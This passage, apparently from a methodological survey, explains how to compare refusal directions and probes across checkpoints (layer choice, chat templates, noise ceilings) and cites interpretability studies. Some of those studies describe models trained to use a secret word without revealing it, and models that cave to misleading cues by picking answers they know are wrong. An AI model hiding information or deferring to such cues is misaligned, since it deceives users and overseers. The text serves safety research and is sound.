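The search selects the direction at the fifth-last token and layer 12 in checkpoint A, and at the last token and layer 16 in checkpoint B. When directions are compared at the same token position and layer, the cosine between checkpoints is always 1, but the cosine between the two selected directions is 0.28. Reporting only the 0.28 would wrongly suggest that fine-tuning had largely replaced the refusal direction.

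The scores that decided this differ by 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B. If the refusal metric varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, its average over 32 prompts has a standard error of about 0.35. Part of that error cancels because both candidates are scored on the same prompts, but chance alone could easily produce gaps this small.

The remedy is to choose the site once, for example on the parent, and read the direction from both checkpoints there. Researchers can still run a second search on the new checkpoint. If the best site has clearly moved, that is a finding about where the model computes refusal, and it should be reported separately from the cosine.

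### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

The highest-scoring site in a search gets its score partly by chance, so it tends to do worse on new prompts. Arditi and colleagues kept this bias out of their reported refusal rates by using separate prompts to extract the candidate directions, choose among them and test the chosen one.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, chose the layer and evaluated its probe on the same data, which they acknowledge as a weakness. They added hints pointing to wrong answers, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to multiple-choice questions and tested whether steering could make a model mention the hint in its reasoning. For each combination of model, dataset and hint, they trained a probe at every layer to predict whether the model would mention the hint. They then steered at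 the layer whose probe had the highest AUC on the test set, and reported that AUC.

On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the reported AUCs for single hints ranged from 0.61 to 0.70, each on about 140 test items. With 140 items split evenly between the two classes, an uninformative probe scores 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.05. The best of 30 such probes would average about 0.60 if their errors were independent, a bias of about 0.10. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real bias is smaller, but the low end of the reported range is still close to what chance could produce.

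In a checkpoint comparison, the same bias can look like an effect of training. Suppose a researcher picks the layer where the parent's probe does best, then reports both checkpoints' scores at that layer on the same prompts. The parent's score includes the luck that got the layer chosen. The new checkpoint shares some of that luck because the prompts are the same, but not all of it, so its score will tend to be lower even if the two checkpoints would do equally well on new prompts. Testing both on fresh prompts removes this bias, but it doesn't make the choice of site less noisy, so searching separately for each checkpoint can still go wrong as in the grid above.

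### Comparing directions from different depths

The low cosine in the grid would mean little if directions naturally change from layer to layer. This concern applies to Nguyen and colleagues because their chosen layers ranged from 1 to 41. They still compared the vectors by cosine because they reasoned that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so vectors from all depths share one space.

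The premise is correct. For one token and two layers $l < m$,

$$r^{(m)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between what the layers in between add, on average, for harmful and for harmless prompts. Both vectors have the same number of coordinates, so their cosine is defined, and the earlier vector remains part of the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

But additivity puts no limit on $\Delta$. If it is perpendicular to $r^{(l)}$ and $k$ times as long, then

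$$\cos\big(r^{(l)}, r^{(m)}\big) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + k^2}},$$

which is 0.71 for $k = 1$ and 0.32 for $k = 3$. The cosine between two depths can therefore be low even if the model has kept everything from the earlier layer and only added to it. Sharing a space lets us compute the cosine, but it doesn't give a concept the same direction at every depth.

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how much directions change with depth in 29 base models, using 17 concepts such as formality and credibility. He computed a difference-in-means vector at each layer and divided the network's depth into segments, each around a peak in how well the concept separates the prompts. For each of the 493 combinations of concept and model, he compared the directions at the start and end of the main segment. The mean cosine was 0.285, and 91.5% of the values were below 0.5. Estimation noise alone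 would have given a mean of about 0.970. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.285 corresponds to a perpendicular addition 3.4 times as long as the original vector.

Moving even one layer can change the direction. Where a segment ended before the last layer, the direction at its end had a mean absolute cosine of 0.828 with the direction at the next layer. Henry used absolute values throughout, so a reversed direction would count as unchanged, and the signed averages may be lower.

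The study is limited as evidence about checkpoints because it compares layers within single base models, and its second version, from August 2026, withdraws several claims from the first. One of its corrected controls is still relevant to the choice of layer. Vectors taken just after a segment outperformed vectors from the layer of peak separation in 341 of the 493 cases, but they outperformed vectors from control layers at a similar depth in only 263, which is no better than chance. Going deeper seems to have helped, but the layer where the segment ended had no particular advantage over others at a similar depth.

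The cosines in the chain-of-thought paper also seem to depend on the layer. On Gemma-3 12B, the GPQA vectors for three of the four hints came from layers 12, 15 and 41 and had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. The fourth came from layer 7, and its cosines with the others were slightly negative. When the team built vectors for all four hints at layer 24, the fourth had cosines of 0.87 to 0.94 with the rest.

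That test is confounded, because the vectors at layer 24 came from scripted completions and the earlier ones from the model's own reasoning. In the one setting where the team compared the two methods at the same layer of this model, the vectors had a cosine of 0.80, so depth probably explains much of the gap. Depth can't explain every low cosine, though, because two of the vectors in the smaller Gemma-3 4B came from adjacent layers, 32 and 33, and had a cosine of 0.05.

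The two papers are compatible because some stretches of a network preserve a direction well and others don't. A researcher therefore has to measure this for the layers being compared. For example, anyone comparing layer 12 of one checkpoint with layer 16 of another should first compute the cosine between the directions at layers 12 and 16 within each checkpoint. If the parent's two vectors have a cosine of 0.3, then a cosine of 0.3 between the checkpoints isn't evidence that training changed anything. Learned maps between layers could correct for the rotation, but they have the same risks as the maps between checkpoints discussed later.

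### How drift varies with depth

Comparing matched layers avoids the problem of rotation, but the result still depends on which layer the researcher reports. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025; not the team behind *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*) tracked the refusal direction through fine-tuning in chat models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 families. They trained each model for 10 epochs on a mix of logical reasoning problems and general dialogue. At successive checkpoints, they extracted the direction again at every layer, using the last token, and compared it with the original.

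The direction drifted in all three models, and the largest shift came within about the first epoch. In the two Llama models, the drift tended to grow with depth. In Qwen2, it was greatest in the middle layers, though the direction drifted strongly in the deeper layers of all three models.

The team suspected that this drift was one reason fine-tuned models refuse fewer harmful requests. To test this, they added a training penalty for changes in how far activations extend along the original direction. A moderate penalty reduced both the drift and the unsafe answers. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the penalty acted on every layer at once, so the experiment can't show which layers' drift mattered.

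*Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares training objectives instead of successive checkpoints. It starts from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trains each in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The two SFT versions used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset because it needs paired answers. Differences between ORPO and the others may therefore reflect the data as well as the objective.

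All three kinds of training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In each model, the directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from reasoning-based SFT. How close the directions were depended on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, all three partly reconverged in layers 13 to 21, after which the cosine similarity between SFT and ORPO fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen3-8B, only SFT and ORPO reconverged in the middle layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B the reconvergence was weakest. Re-extracting the directions from resampled prompts suggests that noise accounts for little of this pattern outside Qwen3-8B.

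The team suggests that Gemma-2-9B behaves differently because Google distilled it from a larger model. This is a guess, because they didn't test it and the three models differ in many other ways.

With profiles like these, the choice of layer could reverse a study's conclusion. A researcher who fine-tuned a Llama chat model could conclude that the refusal direction had persisted by reporting a single early layer, or that it had been lost by reporting a late layer of the same run. For Gemma-2-9B, the three objectives would appear to lead to similar directions at layer 17 but not outside the middle layers.

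Always using a middle layer would also bias the comparison, because the middle layers are roughly where fine-tuning changed Qwen2's direction most and where Gemma's three directions agree best.

A high cosine in an early layer can also be misleading, because the vector there may mostly reflect the wording of the prompts, just as punctuation can inflate stability at the last instruction token.

### Why lengths need normalising

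One way to decide which layers matter is to ask where the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is largest. The raw length of the vector is a poor guide, because activations themselves tend to get longer with depth. Each layer adds something to the residual stream, and if all the additions $u_j$ were perpendicular to the stream and to one another, their squared lengths would add up:

$$\|x_{\text{end}}\|^2 = \|x_{\text{start}}\|^2 + \sum_j \|u_j\|^2$$

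A 32-layer model makes 64 additions, one from attention and one from the MLP in each layer. If the starting vector and every addition had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other, the final length would be about 8. The stream grows faster if the additions partly point the same way, and slower if they partly cancel. In most current models, later layers also need to add longer vectors to have the same effect, because each layer rescales its input to a standard size before processing it. The longer the stream already is, the less an addition of fixed length changes that rescaled input.

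*Beyond Shallow Alignment* handles this by dividing each vector by the average length of the activations at its layer:

$$\hat{r}^{(l)} = \frac{r^{(l)}}{\mu^{(l)}}, \qquad \mu^{(l)} = \frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \|h_i^{(l)}\| + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}} \|h_i^{(l)}\|\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ are the sets of harmful and harmless prompts, with $N$ prompts in each. Suppose a refusal vector has length 4 at layer 10, where activations have an average length of 20, and length 10 at layer 25, where their average length is 100. The vector is 2.5 times longer at layer 25, but its normalised length, which is its length divided by the average activation length, falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Comparisons between checkpoints also need this normalisation if training has changed the overall size of the activations. Normalising does not change the cosine similarity between directions.

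Henry divides by something else, the scatter within each group of prompts:

$$S(l) = \frac{\|r^{(l)}\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+^{(l)} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-^{(l)}\right)}}$$

Each trace is the total variance of one group. This ratio is closer to measuring how well the groups separate, because a vector that is short compared with the activations can still separate prompts well if each group is tightly packed. The two measures can peak at different layers.

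Growing activations also complicate steering comparisons between layers. Nguyen and colleagues added vectors of the same fixed length at early and late layers, so the vectors were probably much smaller relative to the residual stream at layer 41 than at layer 7. Their results for Gemma-3 12B barely changed when they tripled the length from 2.5 to 7.5, which suggests the difference in relative size mattered little within that range.

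Normalised length doesn't determine which layer is best. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* steered Gemma-2-9B towards refusal either at five layers where the normalised vector was long or at the five layers where swapping activations between harmful and harmless prompts had the largest effect on refusal. For the model with reasoning-based SFT, steering at layers 22 to 26, chosen for length, cut the rate of harmful answers to 250 adversarial prompts from 36.0% to 17.2%. Steering at layers 27, 28, 37, 39 and 40, chosen by swapping, cut it only from 38.0% to 32.8%. These were single runs, and their rates differed by 2 points before steering, but they differed by 15.6 points after it.

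The layers chosen for vector length also differed between training methods. For ordinary SFT, they were layers 27 to 31. For reasoning-based SFT, the longest normalised vectors fell into two clusters, at layers 24 to 26 and 36 to 37. The team used the earlier cluster because the later one overlapped with the layers where swapping had a large effect. An automatic search for the longest vector could have picked a layer from either cluster.

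## How chat and thinking templates change the input

Two checkpoints can receive different inputs even when a researcher reads activations at the same token and layer in both. Researchers usually pass an instruction to the tokenizer, which wraps it in the chat template stored with the model's files. Developers often change this template between training stages, so a script that sends the same instruction to a base model, a chat model and a reasoning model will usually give each a different sequence of tokens.

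### One instruction in five forms

Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 uses the example question "What is the capital of France?" The table describes how this question reaches two Llama checkpoints, a DeepSeek distillation built on the same base, and Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model that can answer with or without a thinking block. The researcher supplies no system prompt (general instructions placed before the user's turn) in any row.

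| Checkpoint | Before the question | After the question | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Start-of-text marker | Nothing | The question mark |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Start-of-text marker, system block with two dates, user header | End-of-turn marker, assistant header, double line break | The double line break |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Start-of-text marker, user marker | Assistant marker, tag that opens a thinking block, line break | The line break inside the open block |
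| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | User header | End-of-turn marker, assistant header | The line break that ends the header |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | User header | The same, then an empty thinking block and a double line break | The double line break after the closed block |

Counting token positions from the end of the prompt is unreliable because the templates add different numbers of tokens after the question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's template adds five, the distilled model's adds three, and Qwen3's adds five or nine, depending on the thinking setting. The fifth-last token is therefore the end-of-turn marker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but the word "France" from the question in the distilled model.

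The three thinking templates also stop at different stages of the reply. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that Qwen3 with thinking on can either reason or answer directly, while the template of QwQ, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, opens a thinking block in every conversation. The user sxcasf printed the thinking-on prompt for Qwen3-1.7B and found that it ended at the assistant header, with no opening tag. At the last token of the prompt, Qwen3 may therefore be about to open a thinking block, whereas an R1 distillation is already inside one. With thinking off, Qwen3's block is already closed and the next token belongs to the answer. Qwen describes this setting as a way to align the model with the earlier Qwen2.5 chat models.

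Some of the added text is easy to miss because it comes before the instruction. Llama 3.1's template writes a system block with a knowledge cut-off date and "today's" date even if the researcher asks for no system prompt. The template takes "today's" date from a variable, so if other software sets that variable to the current day, the same script can produce different inputs on different days. Qwen2.5 adds a default system prompt that names the model and its maker, Alibaba Cloud, while Hugging Face notes that Qwen3 and QwQ have no default system prompt. If someone fine-tunes a Qwen2.5 chat model under a template without the default prompt, a comparison of the original and fine-tuned checkpoints will include the prompt's effect.

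A model's own template can change after its release. In a request titled *Update tokenizer_config.json*, erichartford asked the company Neural Magic to correct its compressed copy of R1-Distill-Llama-70B, whose template lacked the opening thinking tag. Neural Magic had copied the model on release day, and DeepSeek had since changed the file. According to the request, without the tag the model often skipped its reasoning or mixed it into the answer. In usage notes quoted in a proposed change by denizkaya2022, DeepSeek similarly wrote that R1 models tend to produce an empty thinking block for some queries. Two researchers could therefore download nominally the same distilled model, use its official template unchanged, and read their directions at different points, one before the tag and the other after it.

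The template used in training may also differ from the published one. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a function in its training library that returns a patched template for many model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, when the original isn't suitable for training. Hybrid models may also lose the option to switch thinking on or off. A community page, *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, claims that the official Qwen 3.8 template raises an error when a user turns thinking off. The only reliable record of the input is the list of token IDs the model received, which researchers can save with the vectors.

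### Separating the weights from the template

If each checkpoint runs under its own template, the difference between their directions mixes a change of weights with a change of input. To separate them, the researcher can run each checkpoint under each template. Call the old checkpoint $A$ and its template $a$, and the new checkpoint $B$ and its template $b$. Write $r_M(t)$ for the vector extracted from checkpoint $M$ under template $t$. The usual comparison then splits into three parts:

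$$r_B(b) - r_A(a) = \underbrace{r_B(a) - r_A(a)}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{r_A(b) - r_A(a)}_{\text{template}} + \underbrace{r_B(b) - r_B(a) - r_A(b) + r_A(a)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The interaction is the difference between the effect of training measured with the new template and the effect measured with the old one. It would be large if, for example, training changed how the model represents harmful requests, but only inside a thinking block.

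In this invented two-coordinate example, the old checkpoint is a chat model, and the new one is a reasoning model trained from it.

| | Chat template | Thinking template |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | (4, 0) | (1, 3) |
| New checkpoint | (4, 1) | (1, 5) |

A researcher who uses each model's own template compares $(4, 0)$ with $(1, 5)$, gets a cosine of 0.20, and could wrongly conclude that the direction was lost. Under a shared template, the cosine is 0.97 (chat) or 0.99 (thinking), so training has barely rotated the direction. Most of the full difference of $(-3, 5)$ comes from the template effect, which is $(-3, 3)$. The weight effect and the interaction add $(0, 1)$ each.

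Suppose instead that the old checkpoint ignores the thinking tag, so that its vector under the thinking template is $(4, 0)$ rather than $(1, 3)$, and the other three cells stay the same. The template effect is now zero and the interaction is $(-3, 4)$. The cosine between the two models is still 0.97 under the chat template, but it is 0.20 under the thinking template. In this example, training has changed the direction, but only under the thinking template. Comparing the models under their own templates gives 0.20 in both examples, so it can't distinguish them.

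The size of the weight effect depends on the template. In the first example, it is $(0, 1)$ under the chat template and $(0, 2)$ under the thinking template. The average weight effect is $(0, 1.5)$, and the average template effect is $(-3, 3.5)$. These averages also add up to the full difference, but only because each includes half of the interaction. Reporting only the averages hides the fact that the effects vary. Reporting the four vectors, or all six cosines between them, is more informative.

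The interaction is also the noisiest of the three estimates, because it combines four vectors. If the vectors' sampling errors were independent and equally large, the interaction's variance would be twice that of the weight effect. Using the same instructions in all four cells cancels some of the error.

### Why neither template is neutral

Two of the four cells are runs that wouldn't occur in normal use. Measuring the weight effect requires running at least one checkpoint on a template it wasn't trained on, and its activations there may reflect the unfamiliar template more than the effects of training. Giving each checkpoint its own template avoids this problem, but then the inputs differ again. Neither problem arises when both checkpoints were trained on the same template, as is often the case when someone lightly fine-tunes a chat model. The tradeoff is most serious when comparing a base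 model with its chat version.

Chat templates also complicate comparisons between R1-Distill-Llama-70B and its parent, even though this is the one R1 distillation whose parent is a chat model. Llama's tokenizer has no entries for DeepSeek's user and assistant markers, so it would split each marker into several ordinary tokens. The researcher can pass the distilled model's token IDs directly to the parent, but those IDs may correspond to reserved tokens that the parent has never learned to use.

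Base models vary in how well they handle chat templates. In one informal set of experiments, the base version of Qwen1.5-0.5B handled its chat template well, while Gemma-2-9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the experimenters changed the wording. Qwen's report on the later Qwen2 models says their pretraining data included instruction data, which may be why some "base" models can already handle the format.

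Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested all four cells in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, but measured behaviour instead of directions. They gave models multiple-choice questions and added a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a user's guess. A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued option with it. The table covers four of their six pairs of models. It shows how often each version of a model caved in each format, counting only questions that both versions answered correctly in that format without the cue.

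| Model | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Base, chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

Post-training seems to have made Llama and Gemma more likely to cave to cues in chat format but less likely to in plain text. The reversal comes from the base models, four of which answered only 11 to 16% of the questions correctly in chat format even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to give up. Qwen2.5-7B could handle both formats, and the two comparisons gave consistent results for it. OLMo-2 caved more after post-training in both formats, but the plain-text increase was no longer significant when scoring used the generated answers instead of the probabilities of the answer letters.

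Gupta and colleagues conclude that comparisons in chat format are misleading, which seems right for these base models. However, the two halves of the table use different questions, with 173 for Llama in plain text and only 40 in chat format, so subtracting one half from the other wouldn't give a clean estimate of the interaction.

In another test, they used the same 383 prompts throughout and measured how much the cue raised the probability of the wrong option. In the Llama base model, the increase was 0.31 in plain text and 0.06 in chat format. In an SFT checkpoint trained from that base, it was 0.47 in chat format. Training appears to have added 0.41 when both models use the chat template, but only 0.16 when each uses its own format. They did not run the SFT checkpoint in plain text, so the interaction between training and format is unknown.

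### How far the input alone can go

A system prompt can change refusal as much as safety training does. In an online discussion of the informal experiments mentioned above, one experimenter reported that Pythia-12B, a base model, refused 13% of harmful requests under a bare template with the labels "User" and "Assistant". With the same weights and a system prompt introducing a helpful and polite AI assistant, borrowed from the chat model Vicuna, it refused 100%.

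These figures need some caution because many of the refusals under the system prompt were what the experimenters call "incompetent", meaning claims not to understand the request or not to know how to help, and Pythia's output was often nonsense. They still matter for anyone who sorts prompts by outcome before extracting a direction, since most of the harmful prompts would count as answered under the first template and none would under the second.

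Changing the input can also shift activations in much the same direction as training does. Gupta and colleagues compared two vectors at the last token of the prompt, using questions in chat format without cues. The first was the SFT checkpoint's average activation minus the Llama base model's. The second was the base model's average activation when eight ordinary dialogue turns came before the question, minus its average on the question alone. The cosine between the two vectors was 0.64 at layer 12 and 0.72 at layer 14. In the two-by-two design, the first vector is a weight effect and the second is an input effect, though both are measured on average activations rather than on a contrast between two kinds of prompt.

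The team then added each vector to the base model's activations and counted how often the model chose the cued wrong option on 120 other prompts.

| Vector added to the base model | Cosine with the SFT vector, layers 12 and 14 | Cued answers, layers 12 and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT minus base, on the questions | 1 | 87%, 88% |
| With dialogue turns minus without | 0.64, 0.72 | 53%, 62% |
| Random | not reported | 18%, 17% |

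Without any added vector, the base model chose the cued option on 18% of these prompts. The dialogue vector clearly had an effect similar to that of fine-tuning, but weaker. The vector's length probably doesn't explain the difference, because larger multiples of either vector never raised the rate in an earlier run.

A third vector suggests that the cosine predicts the effect poorly. The team recomputed the SFT-minus-base difference on ordinary prompts instead of multiple-choice questions. The new vector's cosines with the original SFT vector were 0.70 and 0.68, similar to those of the dialogue vector, but it led to only 28% cued answers. It may have been shorter, which a cosine wouldn't show. The dialogue vector worked about twice as well, and the cosines alone gave no reason to expect that difference.

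The experiment has some weaknesses. Of the 120 test prompts, 45 reused a question from the prompts used to compute the vectors. Without a cue, the steered base model answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the SFT checkpoint, so the two models weren't alike overall.

The form of the dialogue turns mattered as well as their content. When Gupta and colleagues put the same eight texts into the user's message as questions and answers, without chat roles, the cue raised the wrong option's probability by 0.04 instead of 0.14. On 41 prompts that the model answered correctly under both versions, it switched to the wrong option on 19 with the roles and on none without them. The team hadn't planned this comparison, and the 41 prompts came from only 11 questions. The results also don't establish that role markers are enough by themselves to produce the effect.

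Fine-tuning the base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a cue, raised caving in chat format to at least the level of the full SFT checkpoint, which was trained on 939,000 examples. So a measurement under the chat template can change a lot once a model learns to work in that format, even without training on the behaviour being measured. The same could happen with refusal directions, which the experiment did not include.

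### One probe under four prompts

In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to read activations instead of steering the model. They fitted the probe on 1,600 true and false statements in Qwen3-14B, without a chat template. They then trained copies of the model on synthetic documents about a fictional AI assistant, PRISM-4, and applied the probe frozen, meaning unchanged, to each copy in plain text and under three system-prompt settings. The scores below are AUCs, and the second row averages four copies, each trained to show a different habit.

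| Qwen3-14B | Plain text | No system prompt | Generic system prompt | PRISM-4 system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.975 | 0.966 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.980 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.871 |

A comparison in plain text would have missed most of the drop in the probe's score from 1.000 to 0.871. Training appears to have lowered the score by only 0.020 in plain text, but it lowered it by 0.095 under the PRISM-4 prompt. The full drop consists of 0.020 from the new weights, 0.034 from the new prompt and 0.075 from their interaction, so more than half of it appears only when the new weights and the new prompt are used together.

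The comparison favors plain text because the researchers also fitted the probe in plain text. The 1.000 equals the probe's score on its training statements, while its average on subject areas left out of training was 0.947. A probe fitted under the chat template might have scored higher under that template. As with Laubrock's probes, the lower scores don't show that the model has lost the information.

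Some copies varied much more. Nutter and colleagues also trained copies with a tag at the start of each document and then made the resulting weight change 1.5 times as strong. In one of these copies, the probe scored 0.992 in plain text and 0.759 under the PRISM-4 prompt. In a copy of Llama-3.3-70B, however, the change looked larger in plain text. The probe scored 0.909 in plain text, compared with 1.000 in the unmodified model, and 0.950 under the PRISM-4 prompt, compared with 0.984 in the unmodified model.

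### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to give both checkpoints raw text. Most base and chat models can process it, so it is often the fairest choice for comparing a base model with its chat version. But it leaves out the template tokens, which Zhao and colleagues found contribute to refusal. A raw-text comparison can show whether a concept in the instruction has kept its direction, but it gives little evidence of how the model turns that concept into a refusal.

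Plain text also needs careful tokenization. Many tokenizers merge a question mark with the line breaks that follow it, so adding a plain label such as "Assistant" on a new line can change the last token of the instruction. Special markers usually prevent this merging, so the "last instruction token" may differ between plain text and chat format.

Reporting results under both templates gives the most information. This doubles the number of runs, but the extra compute is small because reading activations at the end of the prompt requires no generated text. If the cosine between the checkpoints' directions is high under both templates, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of template. If it is high under only one, the researcher should say which, and check that both checkpoints can follow instructions in the other format before attributing the low value to training.

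Averaging the vectors over templates yields a single cosine, but it can hide large differences between templates. In the first invented example, the averages are $(2.5, 1.5)$ and $(2.5, 3)$, and their cosine of 0.94 fairly reflects the high values under each template. In the second, the averages are $(4, 0)$ and $(2.5, 3)$, and their cosine of 0.64 is far from both the 0.97 under the chat template and the 0.20 under the thinking template. Averaging makes sense over small variations that don't matter to the comparison, such as several plain wordings of the same wrapper, but it is a bad way to combine two templates that put the model into different modes.

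The remaining option is to read activations only at tokens that both templates share. Because attention is causal, this works well when the templates differ only after the instruction. Qwen3's thinking-off prompt is its thinking-on prompt with four more tokens at the end. Within one checkpoint, the activation at the line break after the assistant header is therefore the same in both modes, apart from rounding. A researcher who finds a difference between "thinking" and "non-thinking" directions at each prompt's last token has compared two positions in the same text. Likewise, reading at the assistant marker in an R1 distillation gives the same result whether or not the template then opens a thinking block.

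Comparing activations at shared tokens does not control for differences in the text before the instruction. A default system prompt or a date can affect the activation at every later token, including the last word of the instruction. The researcher has to explicitly set the same preceding text for both checkpoints or remove it from both.

The choice of prompts matters even when the template is identical. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to use a secret word without saying it, then subtracted the original model's average activation from each copy's, using the same kinds of prompt for both. They projected the difference onto the vocabulary to see how highly the secret word ranked. In copies trained to be cooperative, it ranked high when the prompt asked for a clue. On unrelated prompts and direct requests for the word, it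 was harder to find, and in some settings it ranked little better than in a control with shuffled labels. The activations came from the replies, so differences in their wording may have contributed to this result. Still, someone who tried only unrelated prompts could have concluded that training left hardly any trace of the word.

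## What a cosine similarity between two estimated directions measures

Suppose the refusal vectors from two checkpoints have a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. The researcher has matched the token, layer and template, and both checkpoints still use the same coordinates. Even if training never rotated the direction, estimating it from too few prompts can give 0.7. Two unrelated concepts can also give 0.7 if a few strong components dominate the activations. To interpret the number, the researcher needs a ceiling, the highest value expected given the noise in the estimates, and a floor, the value that unrelated concepts would give.

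### The ceiling set by sampling noise

Write the estimated vector in checkpoint $A$ as $v_A = r_A + e_A$. Here $r_A$ is the vector that unlimited prompts would give, and $e_A$ is the sampling error, which averages zero. If the researcher draws separate prompts for checkpoint $B$, the two errors are unrelated, and they drop out of the expected dot product:

$$\mathbb{E}[v_A \cdot v_B] = r_A \cdot r_B$$

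They don't drop out of the lengths, because errors in any direction add to the squared length:

$$\mathbb{E}\|v_A\|^2 = \|r_A\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|e_A\|^2$$

The estimated vectors are therefore too long on average, and since the cosine divides by their lengths, it comes out too small. The size of the effect depends on each vector's reliability, the expected cosine between two estimates made from independent prompt samples in the same checkpoint:

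$$\rho_A \approx \frac{\|r_A\|^2}{\|r_A\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|e_A\|^2}$$

Substituting this into the cosine gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(v_A, v_B)] \approx \cos(r_A, r_B)\,\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". The approximation works well when the error is spread over many coordinates, because the estimated lengths then vary little from sample to sample.

If the reliabilities are 0.75 and 0.95, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.95} \approx 0.84$. An observed cosine of 0.70 then suggests a true cosine of about $0.70 / 0.84 \approx 0.83$. This correction depends on accurate reliability estimates. If the lower reliability were actually 0.65, the corrected cosine would be 0.89.

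Reliability depends on the number of prompts and on how well the concept separates them. With $n$ prompts in each group, and $S$ for Henry's separation ratio (the distance between the group means divided by the typical scatter within a group),

$$\rho = \frac{nS^2}{nS^2 + 2}$$

A direction that only weakens during training can therefore look as if it has rotated. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a direction's orientation unchanged but reduces $S$ from 1 to 0.25. With 32 prompts per group, the reliability falls from 0.94 to 0.50, and the expected cosine between the directions estimated at the two checkpoints is 0.69. With 512 prompts per group, the expected cosine is 0.97.

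Most researchers run the same prompts through both checkpoints, which breaks the assumption of independent errors. For example, two identical checkpoints give a cosine of exactly 1 on the same prompts, however unreliable the vector is, and dividing by a ceiling below 1 gives an impossible value above 1. To use the formula, a researcher can split the prompts in half at random, extract $A$'s vector from one half and $B$'s from the other, and divide their cosine by a ceiling computed from the two halves within each checkpoint. Repeating this over many splits gives a steadier estimate. The uncorrected cosine on shared prompts is still useful, but it describes a change on those prompts that may not hold for others of the same kind.

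### Why bootstrap cosines run high

Researchers often check stability with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws prompts with replacement from the original sample. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports cosines from 64 such resamples of its 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They were above 0.9, except in the early-to-middle layers of the post-trained Qwen3-8B models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8.

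Cosine similarities computed from resamples are not reliabilities. Every resample is drawn from the same original prompts, so it inherits the original sampling error and adds a second error of about the same size. Two resamples therefore agree partly because they share the original error. If each resample is as large as the original sample, the expected cosine between two resamples is about $1/(2-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the reliability, and the expected cosine between a resample and the full-sample vector is about $1/\sqrt{2-\rho}$.

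| Reliability | Resample and full sample | Two resamples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The top row is troubling because a pure-noise vector still gets a bootstrap cosine of 0.5 between two resamples, or 0.71 between a resample and the full sample. The paper doesn't specify which comparison it used. The Qwen3-8B values of 0.7 to 0.8 imply reliabilities of about 0.57 to 0.75 if it compared pairs of resamples, but 0 to 0.44 if it compared each resample with the full sample. Values above 0.9 are reassuring in both cases because they imply reliabilities of at least 0.89 and 0.77, respectively.

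The team suggests that refusal interacts differently with the early layers of Qwen3-8B, where language understanding is still forming. A simpler possibility is that harmful and harmless prompts separate only weakly in those layers, which would lower the reliability given by the formula above. If so, low cosines between training methods there would be weak evidence that the methods produced different directions.

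### The same checkpoint with other prompts

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* comes closer to measuring reliability because it uses repeated small samples from larger pools. All the cosines below come from one checkpoint, Gemma-2-9B-IT, at one layer and one template token, so training cannot explain any of the differences.

When each sample contained 32 refused harmful prompts and 32 answered harmless ones, the average cosine between directions estimated from different samples of the same category ranged from 0.956 to 0.990. The lowest value came from a mixture of five categories and the highest from crime-related requests alone, as expected if more varied prompts add scatter. Some values are probably too high because the samples overlap. Two categories had only about 50 harmful prompts, so any two samples of 32 had to share at least 14 and would share about 20 on average.

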